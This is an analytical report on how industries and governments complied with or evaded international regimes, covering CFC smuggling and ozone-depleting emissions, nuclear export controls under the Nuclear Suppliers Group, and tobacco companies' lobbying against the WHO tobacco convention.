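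The American government acted quickly, forming a task force in 1995 from the FBI, the customs service, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Justice. Between 1998 and mid-2003 it secured 119 convictions, including guilty pleas, and courts imposed 76 years of prison, $40 million in fines and $30 million in restitution. Agents seized 900 tonnes of CFCs, no more than an eighth of what had entered in 1994–95. If enforcement reduced the trade, as the Agency believes, it did so mainly by deterring people.

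Europe was slower, even though industry analysts put its black market at 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year. The first big case came to light in 1997. Taifun, a German company, had been selling Chinese CFCs as recycled stock from the German military. A Belgian buyer noticed Chinese markings on the cylinders, had the gas tested, found it too pure to be recycled and told the authorities. By then Taifun had imported 650 tonnes of CFCs over three years. At the prices above, they would have brought in about $21 million more than they cost. The company's director received a suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000, roughly 1 per cent of that sum.

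The parties agreed in 1997 to require licences for all imports and exports of the chemicals, which made smuggling harder but did not end it. A Chinese exporter that had used up its licence in 2005 offered to ship CFC-12 in packaging for a legal refrigerant. Smugglers were also targeting developing countries by then. From early 1999 to mid-2000, traders smuggled an estimated 880 tonnes into India from Nepal, some of it by handcart, because India taxed CFC imports at 54 per cent and Nepal at 5 per cent. Most of this gas came from European factories, which could still legally produce CFCs for developing countries. Prosecutions and a European ban on selling and using CFCs shrank the market in rich countries, and China's closure of its plants, due by 2007, then removed the main source.

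### Paying Russia's factories to close

As a party to the ozone treaty, Russia should have stopped making CFCs by 1996. In 1995 it told the other parties that it would miss the deadline, as did Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. Russia had earlier ignored repeated requests for even an estimate of its production. The committee that handled such cases could discuss them, publicise them and make recommendations, but it had no penalties of its own. Its influence came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund that would pay for Russia's transition only if the committee approved a plan. The committee would not approve one without the missing data.

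The Soviet collapse had made the problem worse by halving Russian CFC consumption, to between 5,000 and 10,000 tons a year, while the factories still made 35,000 to 40,000 tons. In RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997), the World Bank adviser Kenneth Newcome said that the surplus had pushed black-market prices so low that the alternatives to CFCs were no longer attractive. Leakage therefore added CFCs to the air and also took customers from companies that had invested in substitutes, including DuPont.

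The factories could have produced far more, up to about 140,000 tons a year. Russia had only about 9 per cent of world production but almost half of world capacity, according to *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*, a report by the environmental news service edie.

The World Bank negotiated with the seven main producers and proposed paying them $27 million for lost profits and the social costs of closing. The companies seem to have settled for little, given that the Bank valued the illegal trade at $300 million a year or more, but most of the black-market profit probably went to brokers and sellers further along the route. Donors still hesitated, and by March 1997 they had offered only about $15 million. Ten countries later committed $19 million and the GEF added $10 million, with a separate $60 million to help Russian CFC users change their equipment. The GEF put the cost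 of closing the plants at 20 cents a kilogram.

edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* reports that the Bank paid the seven companies $17.3 million only after confirming that production had ended, and planned to monitor the sites for five years. The programme aimed to close the plants by 2000, four years after Russia's deadline. Paying firms to stop something their government had already promised to end could encourage others to hold out for money, but the alternative here was to rely on a government that had said it could not comply.

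### CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11 was once a standard ingredient of insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2006, and the worldwide ban took full effect in 2010. In May 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and elsewhere reported that somebody was probably still making it. Their paper, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues' *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), relied on a simple balance:

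emissions = amount the atmosphere destroys + change in the amount in the air

Suppose, in round numbers, that the air holds 5 million tonnes of the gas and destroys 2 per cent of it a year, or 100,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, people must have released 60,000 tonnes that year. Emissions from old foam and equipment should have dwindled, so the amount in the air should have kept falling at least as fast as before. Instead the fall slowed after 2012. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent. They warned that the true rise might be as little as half that, because changes in the upper atmosphere can also affect how fast the gas disappears.

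The global figures were only weak evidence that some of the gas came from eastern Asia. A second team, including Matthew Rigby and Sunyoung Park, used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 readings jump when polluted air passes over. The jumps had grown since 2012. The team traced the air to its source with computer models of the wind and estimated that eastern China's emissions had risen from about 6,400 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to 13,400 in 2014–2017, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019) notes that this explained only 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The network had no stations in South America, Africa or other parts of Asia, so the rest went untraced.

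By then, Environmental Investigation Agency staff posing as buyers had found 18 factories in ten Chinese provinces that admitted to using CFC-11, the Agency reported in *Blowing it* (2018). Traders told the investigators that most Chinese foam makers used it too, because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. The foam makers therefore benefited, as did whoever was producing the gas.

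Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, and the national plastics industry association called on companies to boycott illegal foaming agents. Measurements published in 2021 showed that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below their level before 2013. Global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. The rise had taken five or six years to detect, and emissions returned to their old level within about a year and a half of the first paper.

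The crackdown may not be the only reason emissions fell. Eastern China's emissions of two related chemicals, one of them a raw material for CFC-11, dropped a year or two before its CFC-11 emissions did. This suggests that production was already declining in 2017–2018, perhaps partly before the exposure. Some of the damage is still to come, since foam releases its gas slowly and eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* (2019) estimated that the extra emissions had done very little harm to the ozone layer so far. Recovery would come about two years late if most of the new gas had gone into foam and production took another ten years to end.

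### The feedstock exemption

The chemicals that now most threaten to delay the ozone layer's recovery escape into the air legally. The treaty's definition of production excludes chemicals that companies use as feedstock, meaning raw material for other chemicals. The parties saw little risk in this because feedstock turns into other chemicals inside the factory. In 1994 the treaty's technical panel estimated that well-run plants let about 0.5 per cent of their feedstock escape, and it expected total emissions to shrink.

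Both expectations proved wrong. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates typical losses at 3.6 per cent, made up of 2.5 per cent in making the feedstock, 0.5 per cent in distributing it and 0.6 per cent in converting it. For carbon tetrachloride, which harms ozone slightly more than CFC-11 does, the paper uses 4.3 per cent. Feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024.

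The growth comes partly from efforts to fix other environmental problems. Companies use carbon tetrachloride to make the refrigerants that are replacing HFCs, the climate-damaging successors to CFCs, and they use HCFC-142b to make a plastic for electric car batteries. HCFC-22 is used to make non-stick coatings and other polymers. Factories made close to a million tonnes of it in 2019, over 70 per cent for feedstock. If 0.5 per cent of 700,000 tonnes were lost, that would be 3,500 tonnes, and at 3.6 per cent it would be about 25,000. The makers of these products and their customers gain from the exemption because they don't have to pay for plants that leak less.

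Measurements of carbon tetrachloride in the air revealed the error, which had stood for more than twenty years. Emissions should have almost stopped after 2010, but several tens of thousands of tonnes were still escaping every year. Researchers added up the assumed 0.5 per cent loss, by-product emissions from PVC factories and seepage from landfills, but the total was well below the measured emissions. From 2016 onwards they concluded that factories must be losing much more of the feedstock than the panel had assumed, and later estimates built up from industrial data supported this conclusion.

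Losses averaged 3.6 per cent but varied widely between chemicals. *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product* (2024) estimated losses of 3.4 per cent for CFC-113 but only 1 per cent for CFC-114 and 0.5 per cent for HCFC-133a. Factories may convert the last two on site without storing or shipping them. If so, the panel's figure was achievable for some processes, and the mistake was to apply it to all of them.

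Reimann and colleagues calculate that chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073 if feedstock losses continue at current rates, compared with 2066 if losses fell to 0.5 per cent. They put the delay at 6 to 11 years, assuming that most of the growth in feedstock production ends in 2034. If production kept growing until 2050 as it has in the past decade, the delay would be well over ten years. Official projections had already slipped from 2049 to 2066. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes that slip to revised models as well as to feedstocks and old equipment. The delay from lawful feedstock production looks several times larger than the one from illegal CFC-11, although the two studies measure recovery differently. Countries must report how much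 feedstock they make and use, but the treaty sets no limit on either.

### What air measurements added to company reports

Under the treaty, companies report to their governments and governments report to a secretariat. Many early reports never arrived, and in 1995 about half the parties had yet to send their figures for 1993. Victor found that the secretariat and the committee pursued missing data but had never formally challenged the accuracy of the data they received. A government that doesn't know about an illegal factory will report zero in good faith. Even accurate feedstock reports can miss emissions, because they cover how much companies use and not how much escapes.

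Scientists used air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to estimate China's CFC emissions without relying on honest reporting or needing permission to enter factories. Measurements from the same stations later showed that the emissions had fallen. The method works unusually well for CFCs because they have no natural source and stay in the air for decades, and because legal production was so low by 2012 that a few thousand extra tonnes stood out. In the mid-1990s, when factories in Russia and the developing world were still openly producing CFCs, scientists could not have used air samples to distinguish contraband from legal gas. Customs officers, informers and undercover buyers had to find the contraband.

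The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* acknowledges that in 2019 the measurements still could not identify a company, or even an industry. They also detect gas only once it escapes, which for foam can be years after manufacture. Governments could at least close the gaps in coverage by building more monitoring stations, as the researchers urged in The Conversation (2019).

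## Nuclear exporters and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The illegal CFCs from eastern China did little harm to the ozone layer, but a single enrichment or reprocessing plant can supply a nuclear weapons programme. A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which contains far more uranium-235 than ordinary reactor fuel does. Enrichment plants produce the uranium. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a working reactor, and reprocessing plants extract it from the used fuel. A country that buys a reactor but has neither kind of plant can generate electricity but cannot extract the plutonium from its used fuel.

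*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) lists Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden among the few countries besides the superpowers that could build nuclear facilities early in the Cold War. Each had only a few firms that could do the work, and a reactor is too large to export without the government noticing. An agreement among a handful of governments could therefore cover most of the trade.

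The same firms had strong reasons to undercut each other. Suppose two vendors bid for a reactor contract that will earn the winner $100 million, and the buyer would also like a reprocessing plant. (The figures are invented.) If both vendors refuse to supply the plant, each has an even chance of the contract, worth $50 million on average. If only one refuses, the other wins the $100 million. If both offer it, each again averages $50 million, but the buyer gets a source of plutonium. Each vendor does better by offering the plant whatever its rival does, yet a rule that restrained both would cost them almost nothing, because they could still sell the reactor alone as a substitute. A rule that put a whole country off limits would cost them more, because they would lose the reactor sale too.

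### Selling to India and South Korea

India gained a lot from this competition among nuclear exporters. In 1951 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with France, then let other Western governments learn enough about the talks to worry them. A British official complained that Britain was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain supplied a better research reactor design than the French one and left India with more control over the reactor. The United States and Canada agreed to supply another reactor, CIRUS, partly because Washington feared that India would turn to the Soviet Union.

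India refused to put imported facilities under international inspection and accepted only bilateral arrangements with its suppliers. An American company, Vitro International, helped design India's reprocessing plant and apparently needed no export licence. India first produced plutonium in 1964. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor.

Gheorghe illustrates the buyer's advantage by counting combinations. A buyer that can choose any four of ten suppliers to bid against each other has 10! ÷ (4! × 6!) = 210 possible groups of bidders. With only five suppliers to choose from, it would have five possible groups. These counts exaggerate the buyer's power, since two determined rivals are often enough to start a bidding war, but they show how quickly options shrink when sellers leave the market or agree on terms.

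Governments also competed on behalf of their firms. When South Korea invited bids for nuclear power plants in the 1960s, companies from five countries responded, and the choice narrowed to British and American vendors. Britain's natural uranium reactors would have made South Korea less dependent on American fuel and given it more room to pursue a weapon. The American bid won with the help of loans from the US Export-Import Bank and political pressure from Washington.

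### From the Zangger Committee to the London guidelines

Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, parties may supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to make it, to countries without nuclear weapons only if safeguards apply. Safeguards are the accounts and inspections through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts material to weapons. The treaty did not list the equipment, so an exporter that read the phrase narrowly could take business from one that read it broadly.

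In 1971 the main exporters began meeting in what became the Zangger Committee to agree on a common reading. They could not bind each other. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026), most members instead wrote identical letters to the IAEA declaring that they would apply the agreed list and conditions through their own export laws. The IAEA published the letters on 3 September 1974, less than four months after India's test.

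The committee had two weaknesses. France, an important exporter, stayed outside it because it had not joined the NPT. The committee could also control only what the treaty covered. In 1977 Belgium, Italy and Switzerland objected that adding plants for producing heavy water, which some reactors need, would amount to rewriting the treaty. They agreed to control these plants under a separate set of guidelines (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2016).

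Those guidelines came from private talks in London, which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and West Germany began in 1975. The group later became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India's test had shown that a buyer could misuse civilian technology, and several pending sales made the matter urgent.

West Germany agreed in June 1975 to provide Brazil with up to eight reactors and with enrichment and reprocessing plants. Westinghouse, the American vendor already building Brazil's first reactor, could not match the offer because the US government would not let it export enrichment or reprocessing plants. West Germany refused to cancel the deal but required safeguards. Brazil has finished only one of the German reactors. Meanwhile, French engineers were preparing to build reprocessing plants for Pakistan and South Korea.

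Washington stopped the South Korean sale by pressuring everyone involved. France agreed to withdraw if somebody compensated it. Canada threatened to withhold the reactors it was selling South Korea, and the United States threatened to stop financing American ones. South Korea began to back down in January 1976. Before then, American intelligence analysts had thought it could have a bomb within ten years. France abandoned the Pakistani contract in 1978, also under American pressure, but by then Pakistan was working on enrichment as another route to the bomb.

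France and West Germany had been reluctant to join the London talks. In January 1978, fifteen governments, including these two and several Soviet allies, sent the IAEA a common set of guidelines, which it published the following month (IAEA 1978). Gheorghe reads the guidelines as a demand that members not sell enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none. The guidelines left members free to compete for reactor contracts.

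### How the guidelines reach a firm

A company that wants to export a reactor component applies to its own government for a licence. Officials check whether the component is on the Group's "trigger list" of nuclear materials and specially designed equipment. The Center on Global Energy Policy explains that the list is so named because exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for safeguards. The buyer's government must also give formal assurances about how it will use the item and whether it will pass it on. If the officials are satisfied, they issue the licence, and no other member has to approve it.

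At first the safeguards had to cover only the exported item and the facility that used it, so a country could run an imported reactor under inspection and a secret one next door. In 1992 the Group required full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities, as a condition of supplying any country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* notes that the rule did not cover contracts from before 3 April 1992. Governments could also make exceptions for safety. Exporters later used both exceptions.

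The guidelines are not legally binding. The Group described its workings in a paper the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The Group has no secretariat or regular budget, and Japan handles its paperwork. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule change or a new member.

The Group's own paper says that it takes no collective decisions on licences, but Gheorghe describes a consensus rule under which one member's objection would stop a sale. Members share information about exports they have refused. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this a "no undercut" policy, because it gives other members the chance to refuse the same buyer. For goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, a member must consult the country that refused before approving the sale, but it can still go ahead afterwards.

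A firm that exports without a licence can be prosecuted at home, but a government that licenses a sale it should have refused has to explain itself at the Group's next meeting and faces no penalty from the Group. This arrangement is weaker than the ozone treaty, which closed members' markets to countries that did not join.

### Machine tools for Iraq

The 1978 list covered equipment designed for nuclear use. Iraq, a party to the NPT, got around it by buying the machines that make such equipment. For example, the list included the thin, precisely shaped rotor that spins at great speed in a uranium centrifuge, but not general-purpose machines that could shape metal tubes.

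Iraqi agents bought equipment widely in Europe during the 1980s. The German company H+H Metalform supplied machines for forming rotors. Matrix Churchill, a British toolmaker that Iraqi interests bought in 1987, exported computer-controlled lathes with British licences. Prosecutors later charged three of its executives with deceiving the government about what the lathes were for. The trial collapsed in 1992 after a former trade minister, Alan Clark, admitted that he had known of the likely military use. The government and the firm both wanted the sale, and national licensing gave no protection.

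Companies had broken a stricter regime at about the same time. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted high-technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets advanced milling machines anyway. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which draws lessons from CoCom for export controls against China, American analysts noticed the result in 1987, when they found that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers. As with the CFC-11 from eastern China, outsiders detected the breach from its effects, years after the sales.

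After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered Iraq's weapons programme, and the Group, which had been inactive since 1978, moved quickly. In 1992 it adopted a second list, covering dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. In 2004 it added a "catch-all" rule that lets governments control an unlisted item if they suspect it is for a weapon. This rule shifted work onto exporters, because a machine-tool maker now had to consider who its customer was as well as check whether the item was listed.

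The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), written for the US Congress, concluded that export controls cannot completely stop a weapons programme but make it slower and more expensive. It also warned that controls depend on cooperation among suppliers. A machine-tool company bears most of the cost of a refused sale, and gains nothing if a foreign competitor makes the sale instead.

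### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which firms supplied the parts. Pakistan used both to build an enrichment programme, largely with components from European companies. From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

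The network divided the work among firms that might not know what they were making. For Libya's order, the Malaysian company Scomi Precision Engineering made thousands of aluminium parts at a workshop near Kuala Lumpur. The company said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Middlemen shipped the parts through Dubai. In October 2003 Western governments had a Libya-bound cargo ship diverted to Italy, where inspectors found the parts.

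Malaysia was not in the Group and had no law requiring the company to seek a licence for such parts. The company differed from the CFC factories that stayed open in the 1990s because, as an outside producer, it did not need to be a rival to the established nuclear firms. The members' controls had made complete plants hard to buy, so the network broke a plant into parts that an ordinary engineering workshop could produce.

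Khan may not have been a private smuggler. Pakistani officials blamed him, but Gheorghe notes that experts doubt their account because the government itself had shown interest in exporting centrifuges. If the state was behind the sales, better licensing in Pakistan would not have stopped them, although better licensing in Malaysia might have.

The UN Security Council responded in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every country to adopt and enforce export controls. Malaysia did not pass comprehensive controls until 2010. It saw little threat to its own security and worried about losing trade. American offers of political and economic benefits, together with a change of leadership, seem to have mattered more than the resolution.

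The economic worry was probably exaggerated. Jones and Karreth (2010), in *Assessing the Economic Impact of Adopting Strategic Trade Controls*, compared countries' economic performance with their adoption of controls and found no reduction in high-technology trade. The US State Department, which was trying to persuade countries to adopt controls, commissioned the study. The finding concerns whole economies, so individual companies could still have lost customers.

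Conroy (2016), in *Keeping Up with the Neighbors*, a paper from the US Air War College, tested whether countries that respect the law at home follow non-proliferation rules more closely. He measured respect for law by the share of a country's money that people keep in less liquid forms such as savings deposits:

(broad money − cash and other instantly available money) ÷ broad money

The ratio is the share of a country's broad money that is not instantly available, so a country with broad money of 100 and instantly available money of 30 has a ratio of 0.7. The ratio should be higher where people trust the courts to enforce contracts, because they should keep more of their money in banks. Conroy compared countries' ratios with a nuclear security index covering 176 countries. The ratio predicted a country's overall score on the index but not how fully it had implemented Resolution 1540. Compliance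 among neighbouring countries predicted both.

Pressure or imitation within a region may therefore matter more for export controls than general respect for the law. However, the index mostly measures laws and official commitments, so these results cannot show whether a company in Kuala Lumpur or Dubai would turn down an order.

### Did agreement among suppliers slow the spread?

Gheorghe argues that competition among suppliers explains much of the spread of nuclear weapons, and that great powers slowed the spread by organising the suppliers into a cartel. She argues that this is easiest when one power dominates, or when two have a mild rivalry. To test this, she used archives and interviews to identify the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants, then compared the number of suppliers with the number of countries acquiring weapons.

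| Period | Great-power relations | Supplier controls | States acquiring weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two powers, intense rivalry | Weak | 7 |
| 1975–90 | Two powers, milder rivalry | Strong | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One dominant power | Very strong | 1, while South Africa gave its weapons up |

The rate fell from about one country every four years to one every eight, and then to one in 24 years. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975, and the few that continued had strict safeguards. Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa, which could have become suppliers outside the Group, later joined it.

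The pattern fits the argument, but ten countries in three periods make a small sample. The first seven include the United States, which built its bomb before there was a market. The Group was also inactive between 1978 and 1991, when the spread slowed. Published guidelines may have been enough to coordinate exporters without meetings, or something else may have slowed the spread. In South Korea, for example, American threats over finance and trade stopped the sale at about the time the suppliers were agreeing on their rules.

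The data also leave out much of what firms did. Gheorghe reasoned that firms need government approval to export, so she counted countries as the suppliers. She also counted whole facilities but not components, so the totals omit Iraq's machine tools and Khan's centrifuge parts. Her measure works well for detecting whether governments stopped selling complete plants, but poorly for leakage through small suppliers.

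Other researchers doubt that commerce was the main cause of sensitive sales. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, built a dataset of such transfers and found that a supplier's strategic position best predicted whether it helped another country. Fuhrmann (2008), in *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that suppliers used civilian nuclear trade for strategic purposes and that non-proliferation norms had little effect. A government may, for example, help an enemy of its enemy. Competition could still play a role, since a government with a strategic reason to sell can use the threat of losing business to justify the sale. But these findings suggest that protecting vendors from undercutting would not restrain a government that wanted the buyer to have the technology.

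The evidence is fairly good that agreement among suppliers made enrichment and reprocessing plants hard to buy openly. The evidence is weaker on how many more countries would have built nuclear weapons without that agreement.

### Exceptions for India and Pakistan

India never joined the NPT and kept part of its nuclear programme for weapons, so the 1992 rule closed its market to most foreign reactor vendors. Russia kept selling there, relying on a 1988 contract and, for some fuel deliveries, on the safety exception. In 2005 the United States and India announced a plan to resume civilian nuclear trade, which required the Group's consent.

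American companies lobbied Congress for the plan through the US-India Business Council, which spoke of very large orders. The Bush administration also wanted India as a counterweight to China, and this was probably the stronger motive. In September 2008, after several smaller members had resisted, the Group agreed by consensus to let its members supply India's civilian facilities under safeguards. In return, according to *India NSG Exemption* (2008), India offered to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, accept wider inspections, refrain from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

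The American vendors gained little from the change. In 2010 India passed a law that exposed suppliers to claims after an accident, and General Electric and Westinghouse did not build there. Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom, backed by its government, went on to build four more reactors at its existing site in southern India. In December 2025 India replaced the liability law and opened nuclear power to private companies, which may give American vendors another chance.

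China has used the exception for older contracts to sell to Pakistan, another country outside the NPT. By the time it joined the Group in 2004, it had built one reactor at Chashma, in Punjab, and had just signed a contract for a second. In 2010 it announced two more there and said that an earlier agreement covered them. The United States disagreed, but the Group had no way to stop the sale. China has since built two large reactors near Karachi, and work on a fifth unit at Chashma began in December 2024.

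These reactors are under safeguards, so neither case resembles the sale of a reprocessing plant to a country that had none. But both cases weakened the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. Each exception also made the next easier to defend. Chinese officials could point out that the Group had just rewritten its rules for a customer the United States favoured, and Pakistan could ask for the same treatment.

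India and Pakistan both applied to join the Group in 2016. China has blocked India by insisting that new members belong to the NPT, and Pakistan has not been admitted either. The Group's 2026 paper lists 48 participating governments, the same number as in 2013. Requiring consensus has caused similar trouble in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the Arrangement's control lists. If a control list falls behind the technology, a firm can export newer products without breaking any rule.

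### The vendors' own principles and recent sales

In 2008 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think-tank, began bringing reactor vendors together to write their own code. The vendors published their Principles of Conduct in September 2011. The signatories included Areva of France, Atomstroyexport of Russia, KEPCO of South Korea, Westinghouse and the main Japanese vendors. The principles cover safety, security, environmental protection, compensation for accidents, non-proliferation and ethics.

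A vendor that turns down a risky customer has less to fear if its rivals have signed the same code. But no Chinese vendor signed, although China was becoming a serious exporter. The code has no independent inspectors or penalties, and is separate from the system through which nuclear plant operators police each other. Most of its non-proliferation provisions were already conditions of the signatories' export licences, so it is difficult to identify a sale that a company refused because of the code.

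Vendors can use export rules against each other more effectively than a code of conduct. In October 2022 Westinghouse sued Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a subsidiary of KEPCO, in an American court. It argued that the Korean company's reactor contained Westinghouse technology, so the company needed American permission to offer it abroad. The judge dismissed the case in 2023 because private companies cannot enforce the export rules, and Westinghouse appealed. The two companies settled in January 2025, and that June the Korean company signed a contract to build two reactors in the Czech Republic. Like the American CFC makers, Westinghouse wanted a restriction on its own technology to apply to its competitor too.

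Gheorghe expected cooperation among suppliers to weaken as more great powers compete, and repeats the warning in a later book, *Market of Doom*. Recent American policy gives the prediction some support. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its nuclear agreement with the United States, and then bought four reactors from KEPCO. Saudi Arabia has refused to make the same promise, but the United States announced in November 2025 that the two countries had finished negotiating an agreement. Chinese and Russian vendors also wanted Saudi orders at the time.

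That same month the United States said it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. South Korea is now a party to the NPT and has all its facilities under safeguards, so the risk is smaller than in 1975. It is also a major reactor exporter, and could then offer customers fuel as well as reactors.

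## Cigarette makers and the tobacco control convention

The World Health Organization (WHO) hosted the negotiations for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which governments adopted in 2003 and which took effect in 2005. The treaty aims to reduce smoking itself, so cigarette companies would lose much of their main business if every party carried it out fully. They have had good reason to resist it because they had no fallback comparable to that of reactor vendors, which could still sell reactors after they gave up selling reprocessing plants.

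### What the convention requires

Under the convention, governments should tax tobacco heavily, ban smoking in indoor public places, require large health warnings on packets, ban advertising and sponsorship, and help smokers quit.

Article 5.3 concerns the companies' influence on the laws that put these duties into effect. It requires parties to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests "in accordance with national law". It aims to prevent *regulatory capture*, in which rules serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3* justify it by citing an expert committee's finding, based on the industry's own documents, that tobacco companies had deliberately subverted public health policy for years. They advise officials to meet the industry only when strictly necessary. The ozone treaty's technology panel, by contrast,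 included industry experts.

A government that ignores the convention faces no penalty, and parties don't restrict trade with countries that stay out. Governments report on their own progress, and researchers have told The Examination, a news organisation, that the reports are not always accurate.

Almost every country has joined the convention. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation* (2026) counts 183 parties. The United States signed but never ratified, so it attends the treaty's conferences only as a non-voting observer. Its absence matters less than it would in a treaty on production, because governments regulate cigarettes where companies sell them. Philip Morris International has its headquarters in Connecticut and a main operations centre in Switzerland, which also has not ratified the treaty, but the company still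 has to print Uruguay's warnings on packets it sells in Uruguay.

State ownership is a bigger gap. China is a party to the convention and has about a third of the world's smokers, and state-owned companies sell them most of their cigarettes. Its tobacco regulator and its national tobacco company are effectively one organisation, so the government would have to regulate itself. Smaller state-owned companies create the same conflict of interest. *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) reports that Lebanon and Tunisia lowered tobacco taxes to support theirs.

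### The Philip Morris files

Reuters' *Inside Philip Morris’ campaign to subvert the global anti-smoking treaty* (2017) describes thousands of pages of Philip Morris International's internal documents, dating from 2009 to 2016, that journalists obtained in 2017. The company had 600 corporate affairs executives and annual profits above $7 billion, while the treaty's secretariat had 19 staff and spent less than $6 million a year.

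Philip Morris concentrated on the biennial conferences where parties agree on guidelines and decide how to develop the treaty. They usually decide by consensus, so one delegation sympathetic to the company can block or dilute a proposal. At the Moscow conference in 2014, an early draft included a request that parties support excluding tobacco from trade agreements, which would have deprived companies of a legal means of challenging health laws. The final text contained only a reminder that parties could take health into account when negotiating such agreements. Chris Koddermann, who led the company's operation in Moscow, called the change "a tremendous outcome" in an email to his 33-person team.

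During the convention's 2016 conference near New Delhi, Philip Morris executives stayed at a hotel an hour away. A Reuters reporter saw a senior Vietnamese delegate leave the conference centre and get into a van carrying a Philip Morris executive. At the previous conference, Vietnam's delegation had often taken the same positions as the company. Philip Morris confirmed that it had met Vietnamese delegates and said the meetings complied with Vietnamese law. That defence relied on the last words of Article 5.3, which companies read as permitting any lobbying that a country's law allows.

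Philip Morris also wanted governments to send fewer health officials. The first conference, in 2006, had more than six health delegates for every finance delegate, and by 2016 the ratio had fallen to just over three to one. Finance ministries collect tobacco taxes, and some of their officials worry more about that revenue than about smoking.

The files are much better evidence of what the company attempted than of what it achieved. Koddermann had an obvious reason to present the Moscow result as his team's success. A Thai delegate who chaired many of the discussions there said delegates had real disagreements on some issues and that lobbying would not have determined the outcome. In Uganda, the company sent an executive to argue against a strict tobacco law, but the president signed it.

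Part of the campaign relied on other people to speak for the industry. A 2015 planning document discussed arranging protests by tobacco farmers before the Delhi conference. Farmers did protest, though Reuters could not establish whether Philip Morris was behind the protests. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Philip Morris International Collection* includes papers on the company's funding of scientists at Japanese universities. In 2017 the company also pledged about $1 billion over 12 years to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which described itself as independent. Assunta reports that Slovenian members of parliament copied lobbyists' justifications into a bill that delayed plain cigarette packaging by three years.

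### Claims against Uruguay and Australia

Many investment treaties let foreign companies take a government to international arbitration if they believe a new rule has unfairly damaged their investments. Philip Morris used this right against two countries with unusually strict packaging laws.

Uruguay required warnings to cover 80 per cent of a packet and allowed only one version of each brand, so that companies could not sell "light" versions that smokers might think were safer. Philip Morris brought a claim in 2010 under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. In July 2016 the arbitrators rejected it and ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs. Bloomberg Philanthropies, an American foundation that campaigns against smoking, helped fund Uruguay's defence.

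Australia passed a law in 2011 to remove logos and brand colours from cigarette packets. Its High Court rejected the tobacco companies' constitutional challenge in 2012. Philip Morris's Hong Kong company also sued under a treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. The arbitrators dismissed that case in December 2015 because Philip Morris had moved its Australian business under the Hong Kong company after the government announced the policy, largely so that it could sue. They therefore never ruled on whether plain packaging breached the treaty.

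Five countries also filed complaints against Australia at the World Trade Organization. Ukraine suspended its case, and the other four lost in 2018. Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed and lost in 2020.

Neither Uruguay nor Australia suspended its rules while awaiting the rulings, but New Zealand postponed plain packaging in 2013 to see how the Australian cases ended, and its law took effect only in 2018. A former Philip Morris employee told Reuters that the company aimed to scare governments away from regulating. Such delays can make a lawsuit profitable even if the company loses. For example, if three other governments each wait two years to pass a rule that would cost the company $5 million a year in each country, the company saves $30 million. If the case cost $20 million, the company gains $10 million overall.

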